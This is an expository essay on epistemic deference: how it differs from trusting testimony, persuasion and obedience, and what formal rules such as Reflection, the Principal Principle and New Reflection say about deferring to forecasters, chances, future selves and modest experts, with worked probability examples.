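# Epistemic deference: taking another's opinion as a guide to what to believe

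## What epistemic deference is and how it differs from trusting testimony

Epistemic deference is believing something, or believing it to a certain degree, because another person or source does. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is about 40%, then hears a weather forecaster put it at 70% and adopts that figure. She has not seen the pressure charts and could not interpret them. She now thinks rain is 70% likely because the forecaster does, and if the forecaster had put the chance at 20%, she would have adopted that figure instead.

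"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief. People defer to others' opinions about medicine, car repairs, the dates of battles and the distance to the sun, mostly without noticing, and whether they should do so this readily has long been disputed. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the subject, opens with C. S. Lewis's estimate that people hold ninety-nine per cent of their beliefs on authority and Einstein's complaint, in a letter of 1901, that lightheaded submission to authority is the greatest enemy of truth.

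The EA Forum's *Epistemic deference*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines deference as changing one's beliefs in light of what others seem to think, whether or not one has examined their reasons or found them convincing. Most of the philosophical interest lies in the part about reasons. A listener, for example, may have no reason to believe it will rain except that someone who ought to know thinks so. According to the entry, philosophers of knowledge and economists working in game theory have studied when and how far a rational person should defer.

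### Credence, conditional probability and accuracy

The forecaster's 70% is a credence of 0.7. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A conditional probability is the credence a person gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true. For example, the listener may have a credence of 0.6 in rain supposing the sky is red at dawn, even if she doesn't expect a red dawn. That figure is her credence that both will happen, say 0.12, divided by her credence in a red dawn, say 0.2.

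Deference has a compact expression in these terms. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses his own local forecaster as the example. His probability for rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%, and the same goes for any other figure she might have and any other claim about the weather. With H for the claim and x for the forecaster's credence:

P(H | the forecaster's credence in H is x) = x

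Because the formula is conditional, a person can defer to a forecaster before hearing the forecast. To defer in this sense is to be ready to adopt the other's opinion, whatever it turns out to be. A person who changes their mind on hearing the forecast is acting on a readiness they already had.

The usual reason for wanting such a readiness is accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 that it will rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

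Nobody knows tonight which score will apply, so people have to use expected accuracy, which is how close to the truth they expect a credence to be. They compute it by weighting each possible score by how likely they think it is and adding the results. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects that credence to have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and expects the listener's old credence of 0.4 to score 0.30. The gap of 0.09 is the square of the distance between 0.4 and 0.7. In general, someone whose credence is p expects any other credence q to score worse by exactly (p − q)².

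If a listener's credence in a claim would be 0.7 on the supposition that the forecaster's is 0.7, she must expect to be less accurate if she hears that forecast and adopts any other credence. This does not show that she should trust the forecaster that much in the first place.

### Agreement, persuasion, obedience and clues

Suppose a farmer looks at the evening sky and puts the chance of rain at 70%. He then turns on the radio and hears that the forecaster also puts it at 70%. The two agree, but whether he has deferred to her depends on what he would have thought if she had said 20%. If he would have stayed at 70%, he has not deferred to her, because her forecast did not influence his opinion.

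Persuasion also differs from deference, though the two can look the same from the outside. Suppose the forecaster shows the farmer a chart of a front moving in from the west and explains what fronts do. He follows the explanation and moves his credence to 0.7 because of the front. If he learns the next morning that the forecaster was an actress reading a script, he can keep that credence, provided the chart was real, because he saw the front himself. A listener who merely deferred would lose her only reason for hers. Hardwig (1985) draws this contrast sharply in *Epistemic Dependence*, arguing that because the layman is the expert's inferior in the expert's own subject, rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. In most real cases, people follow part of an explanation and take the rest on trust.

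Epistemic deference differs from obeying an order, although English uses the word "authority" for both the person who knows and the person who commands. If a harbour master orders boats to stay in, a skipper can obey while still expecting a fine evening, but he cannot believe the harbour master's forecast of a storm while expecting one. Jäger reports the philosopher McMyler's observation that one can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. Another difference, which Ward (2016) treats as important in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, is that belief comes in degrees and action does not. The skipper either takes the boat out or keeps it in, but his credence in a storm can be 0.3.

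The same person often has authority over both belief and action. In Jäger's example, the head of a fire department has the power to give orders because of her superior knowledge of fires and rescues. Several philosophers have modelled authority over belief on authority over action. One result is preemption, the view that an authority's belief replaces one's own reasons on the matter.

Deference is hardest to distinguish from using an opinion as one piece of evidence among others. Suppose the farmer at first thought rain as likely as not, and the sky and his knee then raised his credence to 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. The forecaster also started from even odds and reached 7 to 3 using satellite images. If her evidence is independent of his and he treats her opinion as a further sign of rain, he should multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, a credence of about 0.84. He has learned from her opinion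 much as he learned from his knee, but it would be odd to say he had adopted her view, since neither of them held that credence beforehand.

Writers use "deference" in different ways. Ward distinguishes strong deference, in which one believes a claim to the degree that the expert professes to believe it, from weak deference, in which one treats the expert's opinion as a piece of evidence and weighs it by one's grounds for thinking the expert reliable. The farmer defers only in the weak sense. The distinction matters more than the label because much of the argument about deference to authorities concerns whether one's own evidence should still count after the authority has spoken.

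### How far, and about what

The listener who went from 0.4 to 0.7 deferred completely, because she adopted the forecaster's credence with no adjustment for her earlier view. Partial deference means moving towards the other person's credence without fully adopting it. One simple model of this is a weighted average. If she had given the forecaster's credence three quarters of the weight and her earlier credence one quarter, she would have ended at 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625.

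Elga illustrates partial deference with a weather forecaster who has all the relevant information but is visibly very drunk. It would be foolish either to ignore her opinion or to adopt it outright. He separates the question of how good we take an adviser's judgement to be from the question of how we should use the adviser's opinion given that assessment. He doesn't try to answer the first question, because he thinks that how to rate forecasters, dentists, maths professors and gossipy neighbours is as vast a problem as how to tell when evidence supports a hypothesis.

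Elga also thinks that complete deference is rare, since it would mean following the adviser whatever her opinion. He will share his forecaster's confidence that it will snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she has gone mad. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people should be less than certain of their ability to pick good advisers. On this account, a listener defers completely only when forecasts are unsurprising. That describes most everyday deference well enough, though the formula above, taken literally, has no such limit.

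Deference can also be local, covering only some questions, or global, covering all of them. Nearly all deference to people is local. Jäger notes that human authorities do not normally have authority on every subject; a virologist, for example, may have none on plumbing. He would also restrict authority to a time, since doctors lose their competence and novices acquire it, and to a particular good such as knowledge or understanding, since the person who knows most about a subject may not understand it best.

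The boundary of a subject is hard to draw. Elga credits Rich Thomason with the point that any sort of evidence might bear on the weather, so anyone who defers completely on the weather potentially defers on how to evaluate evidence of any kind. If a rumour about a burst dam or a theory of volcanic dust could bear on whether it rains tomorrow, then the forecaster's opinion about rain depends partly on how she judges that rumour or theory. Elga accepts that restricting expertise to a subject is at best a rough approximation.

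(In the formal literature "local" and "global" have another, more technical sense. For the author of *Local and global deference*, a global norm tells a person what credence to have in a claim given the expert's entire set of probabilities, where a local norm works from the expert's credence in that claim alone. The two are not strictly equivalent, but the paper's conclusion is that they come apart so seldom that philosophers need not worry about the gap.)

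### The usual conditions

Writers on deference differ over a good deal, but four conditions for complete deference come up again and again, sometimes only as background assumptions.

A person who defers judges that the other person is better placed to answer the question. Elga distinguishes having more information from being better at drawing conclusions from it, and a weather forecaster normally has both advantages over her listeners. The size of the advantage also matters. Jäger says that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

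The question lies within the other's domain. A forecaster's views on mortgage rates are just someone's views on mortgage rates.

Epistemic deference requires access to the other person's real opinion. A listener who wants to defer to a weather forecaster needs to know the forecaster's credence, but she hears only what is said on air. If the station likes its presenters to sound gloomy so that nobody gets caught without an umbrella, they might announce a 70% chance of rain when the forecaster's credence is 50%. A listener who adopted the 70% figure would then not be deferring to anyone's actual opinion.

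Adopting another person's opinion unchanged assumes that the person deferring has no relevant evidence that the other lacks. In Elga's example, a man has been secretly seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should neither adopt her 5% nor ignore her, but should have the credence she would have if someone told her about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a "guru", and reserves "expert" for one whose opinion one can adopt unchanged. If H is the proposition in question and X is the extra information, one defers to a guru's credence in H given X, and to an expert's credence in H.

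Treating someone as a guru can come very close to using her opinion as a clue. If the forecaster would interpret the farmer's sky and knee exactly as he does, then her credence given his signs is also 0.84, and both methods give him the same credence. The methods can differ when she would interpret the signs differently. Suppose she thinks that knees don't help predict the weather. The farmer then has to discount his knee if he defers to her judgement, but not if he merely adds her opinion to his own evidence.

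These conditions concern how things look to the person who defers. Jäger distinguishes the authority someone has because others believe them to be better placed from the authority of someone who really is better placed, which he calls *de facto* authority. A person can have either kind without the other. A careful person with misleading evidence may meet every condition and still defer to a charlatan. Conversely, Elga notes that a person can sometimes reasonably think a wise adviser foolish.

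### Testimony as evidence and testimony as assurance

Deference is easily confused with trust in testimony, because people learn of most of the opinions they defer to by being told them. Testimony, in the broad sense used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, occurs whenever one person tells something to someone else. Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason a hearer gets from being told something.

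On the evidential view, an assertion is evidence like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a typical inference: my friend said that he got a puppy; my friend usually speaks the truth about such things; therefore he got a puppy. On this account, the hearer needs some grounds for thinking that the speaker is reliable, just as someone reading a thermometer needs some grounds for thinking that it works.

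Some ordinary cases challenge the demand for such grounds. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a passer-by the way seems justified in believing the answer, though he knows almost nothing about the passer-by or how honestly people there answer questions. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check whether her parents are reliable. Some philosophers therefore hold that hearers have a presumptive right to believe what people tell them unless there are signs that something is wrong. Their opponents reply that this permits gullibility, for instance towards an anonymous blogger.

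Hardwig argued that having good reason to think that others have good reasons for a claim is itself a good reason to believe it, but is not evidence that the claim is true. Ward, borrowing an example from Fricker, thinks this is right in only one sense of "evidence". If someone is asked what the evidence is that smoking causes lung cancer, "many experts say so" would not answer the question. But if she is asked what *her* evidence is, she could properly cite what she has heard of the epidemiologists' agreement. Ward's account seems better, and on it Hardwig's point does not refute the evidential view, because that view concerns only the hearer's own evidence.

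On the interpersonal view, telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason to believe it. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, starts from J. L. Austin's comparison of testifying with promising. In his example, a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. If he thinks her telling him gives him no reason at all to believe it, she will feel slighted. But if he only overhears her tell someone else and gives it no weight, she has no cause for complaint. Hinchman argues that she invited the man to trust her when she told him the time, and he declined, but she made him no such invitation when he overheard her.

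He does not slight her if he doubts something other than her. He may have seen her unknowingly bang her watch against a lamp-post, or she may have got the time from a third person whom he distrusts. Hinchman takes such exceptions to support the account, since the man does not doubt the speaker herself.

He derives an analysis of telling from this. A speaker sincerely tells a hearer something when the hearer recognises that she, in asserting it, intends him to gain an entitlement to believe it through that very recognition. The entitlement is *prima facie*, meaning that contrary information can override it. He argues that it comes from the hearer's understanding of what the speaker is doing, not from any evidence the hearer has about her reliability. In giving this entitlement, the speaker takes on a responsibility. If the hearer later asks for her grounds and she has none, he can criticise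 her for culpably misleading him, as well as for making a groundless assertion.

Moran reached a similar position in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement and treats believing the speaker as central. On his account, a speaker who tells someone something openly takes responsibility for its truth, and taking that responsibility makes the utterance a reason to believe what was said. Philosophers often call this reason an assurance.

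Two arguments are meant to show that an assurance is not a piece of evidence. The first is that an assurance has to be intentional, while evidence does not. A fingerprint left in an ice-cream shop, for example, is evidence that its owner was there whether or not she meant to leave it. The second is based on the right to complain that a hearer can acquire against the speaker if the claim proves false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attribute this argument to McMyler and Moran, who hold that only a non-evidential assurance could confer that right.

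The best-known objection concerns an eavesdropper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. You and she know the same things about your friend and are equally good at spotting lies. Only you have received an assurance, yet it is hard to see how your belief that the shop is open could be better supported than hers. Another objection is that the analysis makes telling too sophisticated. It requires each party to recognise the other's intentions about recognised intentions, which children do not manage until they are five or six, although they learn from their parents long before then.

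The eavesdropper case seems to be a strong objection to the claim that assurance adds to the support for a belief. It is a much weaker objection to Hinchman's observation about the slighted speaker, or to the idea that telling creates obligations. You could reproach your friend for sending you to a closed shop, while Evelyn, who only overheard, would have less right to do so, or none.

### Deference without telling, and telling without deference

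Evelyn's case also shows how deference differs from trusting testimony. Nobody has told her anything, yet she can defer to the friend as fully as you can, because she has access to the friend's opinion, takes the friend to be well placed, and adopts that opinion. Deference in the formal sense is a relation between two sets of credences, and that relation doesn't depend on how one person learned the other's credences.

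Deferring to a betting price is even less like trusting what someone says. Suppose a market on an election implies a probability of 0.7 that the incumbent will win, and a reader adopts 0.7 as her own credence. No one asserted that probability, and perhaps no bettor believes it. If the incumbent loses, the reader can't reproach anyone for misleading her. The interpersonal view does not apply here, because there is no speaker to trust.

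One can defer even to objective chances, the physical probabilities of events such as a roulette ball landing on red, though they are not a record of what people think. A gambler who knows that 18 of a fair wheel's 37 pockets are red, and therefore gives red a credence of 18/37, or about 0.49, is deferring to the chances. *Deference Done Right* lists chances among the possible "experts", along with highly rational agents, one's own present and future credences, and the probabilities that a body of evidence supports. The rule known as Reflection was originally about one's future self. Jäger allows that theories, traditions and instruments can have authority, but thinks the authority of persons is more fundamental because persons produce the others. That reasoning fits a barometer or an encyclopaedia, but it fits a roulette wheel less well because the wheel's chances are not the product of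 anybody's thinking.

One can also take testimony seriously without deferring to the person who gives it. Suppose a witness tells a detective that she is certain she saw the lodger leave at nine. The detective checks whether the street lamp was working, asks whether the witness has quarrelled with the lodger, finds a bus ticket stamped 9.12, and concludes that the lodger quite likely left at nine. He has used her testimony as evidence but has not adopted her certainty.

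In principle, English law treats this as the proper way to handle even expert witnesses. Ward explains that judges and juries must reach verdicts on their own understanding of the evidence and may not delegate the task to experts. He gives the example of a footwear specialist who reports that her findings lend "strong support" to the hypothesis that the defendant's shoe made a mark at the scene. The jury may well take her word for how strongly the mark supports that hypothesis, but they still have to weigh it against the other evidence on whether the defendant was there. Jurors can therefore defer to an expert on a narrow question without deferring on the wider question that contains it.

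Courts do not always keep to this. In *R v Dallagher*, a witness who claimed expertise in the new field of ear-printing told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had made a mark on a murder victim's window. The judge told the jurors that they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, without criticising that direction, and the prosecution collapsed when DNA from the mark turned out not to be Dallagher's. Ward objects that the science was too primitive for the jury to be sure that the expert's confidence was justified. They could have treated his opinion as some evidence, but they had no good grounds for sharing his certainty.

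### Whether believing anyone is already deferring

The detective's case assumes that one can believe what a person says without deferring to that person. Welbourne maintained nearly the opposite in a 1986 study that Jäger calls pioneering. He wrote that whoever tells another person something assumes authority to that extent, and that "anyone who believes another to that extent defers to authority". Jäger calls this general asserter authority. It requires no formal qualifications. A friend has it when she calls from another country to say that the sun is shining there, and so does a stranger who reads the time off her watch. Their advantage is merely positional, because it comes from being where they can see the answer.

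Welbourne's claim is quite plausible in cases like these. The stranger with the watch meets all four conditions, though only for one question and for about a minute. She is better placed to know the time, she is asked only about the time, she says what she thinks, and the man asking has no evidence beyond hers. If he believes that it is noon because she says so, it is hard to find a difference between his response and the radio listener's, except in how learned the speaker is.

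The detective is a harder case for Welbourne, and whether he is a counterexample depends on what "believes another" means. The more natural reading is believing the speaker, in Moran's sense of taking her word for it. On that reading Welbourne is probably right, because the claim is nearly true by definition and the detective did not take the witness's word for anything. If the phrase instead means coming to believe what someone has said, partly because they said it, the claim looks false. The detective did that, and so does a card player who knows that his opponent always overstates her hand and corrects for it.

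If taking anyone's word is deference, then every language user defers from infancy, and someone who refused ever to defer could not even rely on a stranger for the time. The question would then be how much to defer, to whom and about what. Any theory designed for deference to experts would also be harder to defend. A rule that one should set aside one's own reasons in favour of an authority's belief may seem sensible when the authority is a cardiologist. It seems less sensible when the authority is a stranger with a watch and the person asking has just heard a church clock strike one. Defenders of such a rule have to explain what relevant difference there is between the cardiologist and the stranger, or accept that the rule covers both.

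Even if Welbourne is right, deference can be better or worse founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two people who learn that a plant is poison oak, one from a neighbour who knows a little about plants and the other from a botanist with a doctorate who studies that species. Both may know that the plant is poison oak, and both have deferred to authority in Welbourne's sense, but the belief that came from the botanist seems better supported.

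## Deference as matching another's probabilities

The oldest formal account of deference builds on the listener's readiness to match whatever credence the forecaster has. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, write π for the credences of the person who defers and P for the expert's probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. If q is a claim and t is a number from 0 to 1, the earlier formula for the forecaster becomes the local rule:

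π(q | P(q) = t) = t

The global rule uses the expert's entire set of probabilities instead of a single number. Let ρ be one particular set that the expert might have, such as 70% for rain, 20% for thunder and so on for every claim, and let the dot stand for any claim at all:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

Dorst and colleagues call this rule Reflection.

Anyone who satisfies the global rule also satisfies the local one, but Haim Gaifman found a case in 1988 where the reverse fails. There are three possibilities, 1, 2 and 3. The expert divides her credence equally between 1 and 2 if 1 is actual, between 2 and 3 if 2 is actual, and between 3 and 1 if 3 is actual. A listener who gives each possibility a credence of 1/3 satisfies the local rule for every claim. For example, the expert gives "1 or 2" a probability of 1/2 only if 2 or 3 is actual, and on that supposition the listener's credence in "1 or 2"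 is also 1/2. But if the listener learns all the expert's probabilities, he can work out which possibility is actual. If she is divided between 2 and 3, he becomes certain of 2 while she gives it only 1/2, which violates the global rule. *Local and global deference* proves that the two rules differ only when the possibilities form a ring like this one, with the expert always giving exactly half her credence to the actual possibility and half to the next. Adding even an irrelevant coin toss to the things the expert has opinions about is enough to break this pattern.

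### One form, several experts

Bas van Fraassen proposed the rule in 1984 for a person's own future opinions. In Spohn's (2023) summary, your present probabilities, on the supposition that you will have certain probabilities tomorrow, should equal those probabilities. For example, on the supposition that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, you should be 25% confident of it now. It follows that your credence today must equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each is. If you think you are equally likely to be 80% or 40% confident tomorrow, you should be 60% confident now.

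The rule fails for people who expect to think badly. Van Fraassen (1995) replies that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would derange him. In a more ordinary case, which Elga takes from Christensen, Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he drives perfectly, and he is right not to share that confidence now.

Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, applied the same form to objective chance and called the result the Principal Principle. Masterton (2013), in *Understanding Admissibility*, gives Lewis's wording. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, meaning the credences that a reasonable person could have before getting any evidence. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that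 time. Then:

C(A | X & E) = x

Loewer explains inadmissible information as information about A over and above information about A's chance. Suppose you know that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Learning that it landed heads nine times out of ten yesterday should not affect your credence, because past tosses bear on the next one only as evidence about its chance. But a reliable message from the future saying that the coin landed heads would be inadmissible, and it would be unreasonable to keep your credence at 1/2 after reading it. Vranas illustrates admissible information with a crystal ball that reports the chance of an event and then adds facts about the past and about other chances. The hearer should disregard these additions.

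Gaifman generalised the idea to any expert. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic masters*, describe his construction, which assigns probabilities to claims about the expert's probabilities. His central axiom covers ranges as well as exact figures. If the expert's probability for rain lies between 0.6 and 0.8, then on that supposition the listener's credence must lie there too, whatever the listener supposes about the expert's other probabilities. Shrinking the range to a single number gives the local rule. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that Gaifman used this to define an expert as someone whose probabilities a person adopts merely on learning them. Roussos remarks that this definition is little help in working out who is an expert.

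### Evidence the expert lacks

A listener can trust an expert because the expert has more data or reasons better from data. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, separates these two grounds for deference, which the plain matching rule treats alike. Suppose a clerk can read every rain gauge in the county but is no better than anyone else at interpreting them. Once the listener has seen the same readings, the clerk's opinion is of no further use to him. A statistician who has seen no gauges may have a worthless opinion about rain, but the listener would still like to know what she would conclude from the readings he has.

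Elga's "guru" is an adviser whose reasoning one trusts in this way while having information she lacks. If X is the extra information, the rule becomes:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | X)

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% probability, but a 60% probability conditional on the clouds having been seeded. A man who seeded them himself should then give rain a 60% probability. If she wouldn't know what to make of the seeding, he needs some other way of combining his evidence with hers.

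The amended rule also deals with forgetting. In an example that Elga takes from Talbott, Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have forgotten it in a year. Van Fraassen's rule would require Joe to doubt now that he had sushi. If Joe instead treats his future self as a guru, he defers to what that self would think given this morning's vivid memories, which is that he had sushi.

The matching rule needs a further change for people who lose track of the time. Elga imagines someone waiting for a train that she thinks is 50% likely to come. If it comes, it will come in exactly one hour, but she has no watch. After fifty-five minutes she will wonder whether the hour has already passed without a train, and her confidence will have fallen to 40%. She can foresee this, but it gives her no reason to be less confident now. Elga proposes that she match what her future self would believe *given that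 exactly fifty-five minutes have passed*.

### Two forecasters who may disagree

Most people have access to more than one forecaster, which makes deference harder. Gallow (2018), in *No one can serve two epistemic masters*, imagines two reliable forecasters, Al and Bert, who sometimes disagree. A listener might want to match Al's forecast if she supposes only what Al's forecast is, match Bert's if she supposes only what Bert's is, and adopt a weighted average of the two if she supposes that they differ. Gallow proves that no coherent set of credences can do all of this unless the listener is certain that Al and Bert will agree.

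In his example, a friend has seen both forecasts and remembers that each contained the figure 1/3, but not whether it was the chance of rain or of shine. Each man's forecast of rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3.

Suppose Al's forecast is 1/3. To match him, the listener must have a credence of 1/3 in rain. That credence is a weighted average of her credence if Bert also says 1/3 and her credence if Bert says 2/3. If Bert also says 1/3, her credence is 1/3, because any average of the two forecasts is 1/3. For the weighted average to equal 1/3, her credence if Bert says 2/3 must also be 1/3.

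Suppose instead that Bert's forecast is 2/3. To match him she must have a credence of 2/3, and if Al agrees with him her credence is already 2/3. So her credence if Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3 must be 2/3. It can't be both 1/3 and 2/3, so she must give that pair of forecasts probability zero. The same is true of the pair in which Al says 2/3 and Bert says 1/3. Changing the weights does not help, because the argument uses the average only where the two men agree.

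Gallow's general proof is short. Let A and B be the two forecasts, and let α and β be their weights, which add up to 1. If the listener matches Al and also averages, then supposing that Al's forecast is a,

a = αa + β × (the forecast she expects from Bert)

so the forecast she expects from Bert must also be a. By the same reasoning, if Bert's forecast is b, she must expect b from Al. It follows that the expected value of A × B equals the expected value of A² and also that of B². The expected value of (A − B)², which is A² − 2AB + B², is therefore zero. Since a square is never negative, she must be certain that A and B are equal.

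An earlier blog post, also called *How to serve two epistemic masters*, gives an intuitive explanation of why this must be so. Suppose Al gives rain the surprisingly low probability of 0.01. Bert may well disagree, and there is far more room above 0.01 than below it. The listener should therefore expect Bert's probability to be higher, and averaging the two will raise her own above 0.01. Elga's suggestion that people defer only when forecasts are unsurprising does not solve the problem. Gallow shows that the contradiction returns within any range of forecasts once the listener learns that both lie inside it.

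Gallow would drop the demand that the listener match each forecaster individually. He offers two coherent sets of credences for the example. In one, the listener averages the forecasts and does not match either man's forecast taken alone. In the other, she always follows Al's forecast over Bert's. Her credences in rain would then be as follows.

| What the listener supposes | If she averages | If Al trumps Bert |
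|---|---|---|
| Al says 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Bert says 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| Both say 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Al says 1/3, Bert says 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The 5/12 seems sensible. A listener who has heard only Al should allow for the possibility that Bert would have said something higher.

Wroński and Gyenis extend the result, for cases with finitely many possible forecasts, to every method that puts the listener strictly between two forecasters who differ. They also find that when Al's possible forecasts are 0.3 and 0.7, a listener using such a method can't fully match him if the other forecaster's are 0.4 and 0.8, but can if they are 0.2 and 0.9. Whether she can trust Al thus depends, oddly, on what someone else might say, and Wroński and Gyenis lean towards concluding that the matching rule does not capture trust properly.

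Sometimes a listener can match both experts by going outside the range of their opinions. In Wroński and Gyenis's example, a parent wants to know whether a child ate a cookie with peanut butter in it. One teacher, Dan, remembers only the cookie's colour, and another, Eve, only its shape. Dan's probability will be 0.4 or 0.6, and Eve's will be 0.3 or 0.7. If Dan says 0.6 and Eve says 0.7, multiplying their odds gives the parent a probability of about 0.78, higher than either teacher's. With suitable credences about which forecasts the teachers will give, the parent can use this method and still match each teacher individually. But the method fails for some other sets of forecasts. If Al says 0.8 and Bert always says 0.6 or more, multiplying the odds always pushes the listener above 0.8, so she can't match Al.

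The blog post applies the same thought to two experts that many philosophers would want to keep, objective chance and one's future self. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8. If you will see rain tomorrow, you should be certain of rain whatever the chance was, and if you will see a dry street, you should be certain it is dry. If you won't look outside, you should go with the chance, and if you will see only fog, perhaps you should be at 0.75. Give these four cases probabilities of 0.25, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2, and your overall credence is 0.25 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.8, which equals the chance. So you can have two experts despite Gallow's result, which only rules out settling every disagreement between them by averaging. It seems right that nobody should want to do that.

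### A version for people with ordinary minds

All these rules describe a listener who already has a credence for every forecast she might hear. Roussos thinks this is too much to ask of real people, such as policymakers who take advice from scientists. He imagines someone who opens a weather app and is astonished to see a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. This person has probably never thought about a hurricane in London, let alone how likely the app was to show 30%. He also finds it arbitrary that the rules cover only reports of a claim's probability, since experts also report comparisons, expected values and conditional probabilities.

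Roussos treats deference as a way of revising beliefs, and his model leaves out the fact that the expert made a report. He borrows the method from Richard Jeffrey, who considered someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The person ends up 70% confident that it is green, 25% that it is blue and 5% that it is violet, but cannot state any proposition they learned from the glimpse. Jeffrey took the new credences as given and worked out how the person's other credences should change.

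Roussos does the same with a forecast. Suppose the app shows a 60% chance of rain this evening. The listener sets her new credence in rain, π′(rain), to 0.6 and works out the rest from it:

π′(late) = π(late | rain) × 0.6 + π(late | no rain) × 0.4

If she thinks she is 50% likely to be late in the rain and 10% likely otherwise, her credence that she will be late becomes 34%. Her earlier credence in rain does not affect the result, and she need not have had one.

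Roussos defends treating real experts as if they were ideal. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, but a listener who does not know which way they err can still expect to do better by adopting their probabilities than by keeping her own.

The method assumes that the listener's conditional credences stay the same, but they may change, for instance if the forecast itself leads the railway to cancel trains. For some of the more complicated kinds of report, nobody has found a single rule that settles the listener's remaining credences. The model also seems to make it hard to undo a forecast's effect. A listener who later learns that the forecaster was an actress has no proposition about the report to reconsider, so she needs a new instruction about what to believe. Roussos accepts that his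 approach too fails when experts disagree, because a listener who defers to one expert after another ends up with the last one's opinion.

### Experts who doubt that they are the expert

The more serious difficulty for Reflection arises even with a single expert and an ideal listener. Suppose a patient wants to defer to whoever is best informed about his illness. That person is his doctor, but she is modest and only 80% confident that hers are the opinions to defer to. Let P be the probabilities of whoever is best informed, and let ρ be the doctor's probabilities, so that ρ(P = ρ) = 0.8. Reflection then leads to a contradiction in a few steps.

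1. Reflection applies to every claim, including the claim that ρ is the expert's set of probabilities. It therefore requires π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ) = 0.8.
2. On the supposition that a claim is true, its probability is 1, so π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = 1.
3. Since 0.8 is not 1, the patient can satisfy Reflection only if he gives no credence at all to the possibility that ρ is the expert's set of probabilities.

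Replacing 0.8 with any other number below 1 leads to the same contradiction, so Reflection forbids deference to anyone who might be modest. Dorst and colleagues think this is plainly too strong, and they seem right, since a little self-doubt does not usually make a doctor less worth listening to.

Chance can be modest too, at least on theories where the chances depend on the overall pattern of what happens in the world, including the future. On such a theory, a coin whose chance of heads is 1/2 has some small chance of landing heads a million times in a row. But if it did, the pattern would be different and the chance of heads would never have been 1/2. So someone who supposes that the chance is 1/2 should be certain that this won't happen, even though there is some chance that it will. Lewis held a theory of this kind and had noticed the conflict by 1980. Jenann Ismael's *Raid Dissolving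 the Big Bad Bug* (2008) recounts that he at first despaired of solving it. By 1994, largely because of work by Thau and Hall, he thought it could be resolved with a little fudging about the meaning of "chance".

The repair that Hall and Lewis proposed for chance, and that Elga later defended for rational credences, has become known as New Reflection:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ)

Under New Reflection, a listener who supposes that the expert's probabilities are ρ adopts the opinions the expert would have on learning that her probabilities are ρ. The reasoning is the same as for a guru. When a patient supposes that the doctor is the one to defer to, he supposes something she is not sure of, so he should use the opinion she would have if someone told her. She would then be certain of it, as he is under his supposition, which removes the contradiction. If the expert has no doubts about being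 the expert, New Reflection and Reflection are equivalent. Some philosophers regarded the change from Reflection to New Reflection as a serious problem for Lewis's theory of chance, but Hall argues that they were mistaken.

Dorst and colleagues agree that deference to a modest expert requires New Reflection, but they deny that it is enough. Their counterexample needs only two possibilities. Suppose Ash and Birch are the only horses in a race, and a tipster gives a 0.8 probability of winning to whichever horse is going to lose. The listener knows this about him but has no idea which horse will win, so she gives each 0.5.

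The listener nevertheless satisfies New Reflection. Suppose the tipster has the probabilities that favour Birch. He has them only if Ash is going to win, so on that supposition she is certain that Ash will win. His own probability for Ash, given that he has those probabilities, is also 1. The two probabilities match in the same way if his probabilities favour Ash.

Yet if someone offers an even bet on the race, the tipster will always back the loser, so the listener would do better to toss a coin than to let him choose for her. He is also less accurate than she is. Her credence in the winner is 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, while his is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.64.

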